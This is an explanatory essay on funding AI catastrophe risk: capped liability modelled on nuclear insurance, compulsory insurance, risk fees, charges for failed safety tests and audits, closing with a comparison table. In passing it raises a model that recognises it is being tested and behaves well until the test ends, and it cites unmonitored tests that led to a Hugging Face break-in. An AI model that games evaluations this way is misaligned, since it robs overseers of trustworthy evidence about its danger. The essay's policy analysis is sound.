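Today the operator's own insurer would pay the first $500 million after an accident. If that ran out, every company with reactors would have to contribute, and the maximum is more than $150 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions could total about $16 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress would decide whether victims received more.

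Each company therefore has money at stake in the others' safety. Oxford University's law faculty blog describes a version for AI, in which developers would share any damages that one of them could not pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But if five developers each own $10 billion, together they could pay for only 5% of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster.

Compulsory insurance up to a cap of $20 billion would raise the expected yearly cost for the developer that owns $10 billion from $10 million to $20 million. For a developer that could pay $300 billion, the cap would reduce that cost from $300 million to $20 million.

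*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) supports limited liability with compulsory insurance for AI developers, who would also be liable for events that could easily have been catastrophic. Weil objects that the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability suits nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, he argues, and a cap would give developers less reason to find out.

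### Charges that need no accident

A government could charge developers for the risk directly. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. In the paper's example, the fee is $1 billion a year. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers, though honest experts can still be wrong. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work because a developer's contribution to the risk is hard to measure, unlike carbon dioxide emissions.

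The government could instead charge developers whose models fail a safety test. Suppose that half of all models as dangerous as the one in the example fail a yearly test. A $2 billion charge for failing would then cost the developer of such a model an average of $1 billion a year. But if 5% of safe models also failed, the developer of a safe model would pay an average of $100 million a year.

Developers should not choose the tests, because they would have a reason to pick easy ones or run fewer. One solution is to charge every developer the full amount unless an independent tester finds evidence that its model is safer. The tester would have to keep the questions secret and change them often, or developers could train their models to pass. Even a good test would miss a model that recognized it was being tested and behaved well until the test was over.

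Audits of a developer's safeguards avoid some of these problems. For example, an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and imposed a charge without estimating how dangerous the models were. The European Union can already fine developers of the most powerful models for neglecting required safety evaluations, even if nobody has been harmed. Neglected testing is easier to prove than a risk of catastrophe, but the fines may have little connection with the size of that risk.

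The table compares these tools for the developer that owns $10 billion and creates an expected $1 billion of harm a year.

| Tool | Developer's expected yearly cost | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability | $10 million | Victims of smaller accidents would otherwise bear the loss | The developer can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Higher damages in smaller cases | Up to $1 billion | Small accidents cost the developer too little | Someone must notice an accident and trace it to the right developer |
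| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion, no cap on liability | $30 million, including its own assets | The developer pays before any accident | Insurers may misjudge the risk, and most of the harm exceeds the cover |
| Insurance with liability capped at $20 billion | $20 million | Victims can count on some compensation | Nobody in the industry pays for harm above the cap |
| Government fee based on risk | $1 billion if the estimate is right | Neither an accident nor a solvent developer is needed afterwards | The estimate may be badly wrong |
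| Charge for failing a safety test | $1 billion if the test catches half of such models | A hidden danger can cost the developer money before it causes harm | Some dangerous models pass, and developers may train for the test |
| Fine after an audit of safeguards | Depends on the fine | Neglected precautions cost money before an accident | Good safeguards on paper may not stop a capable model |
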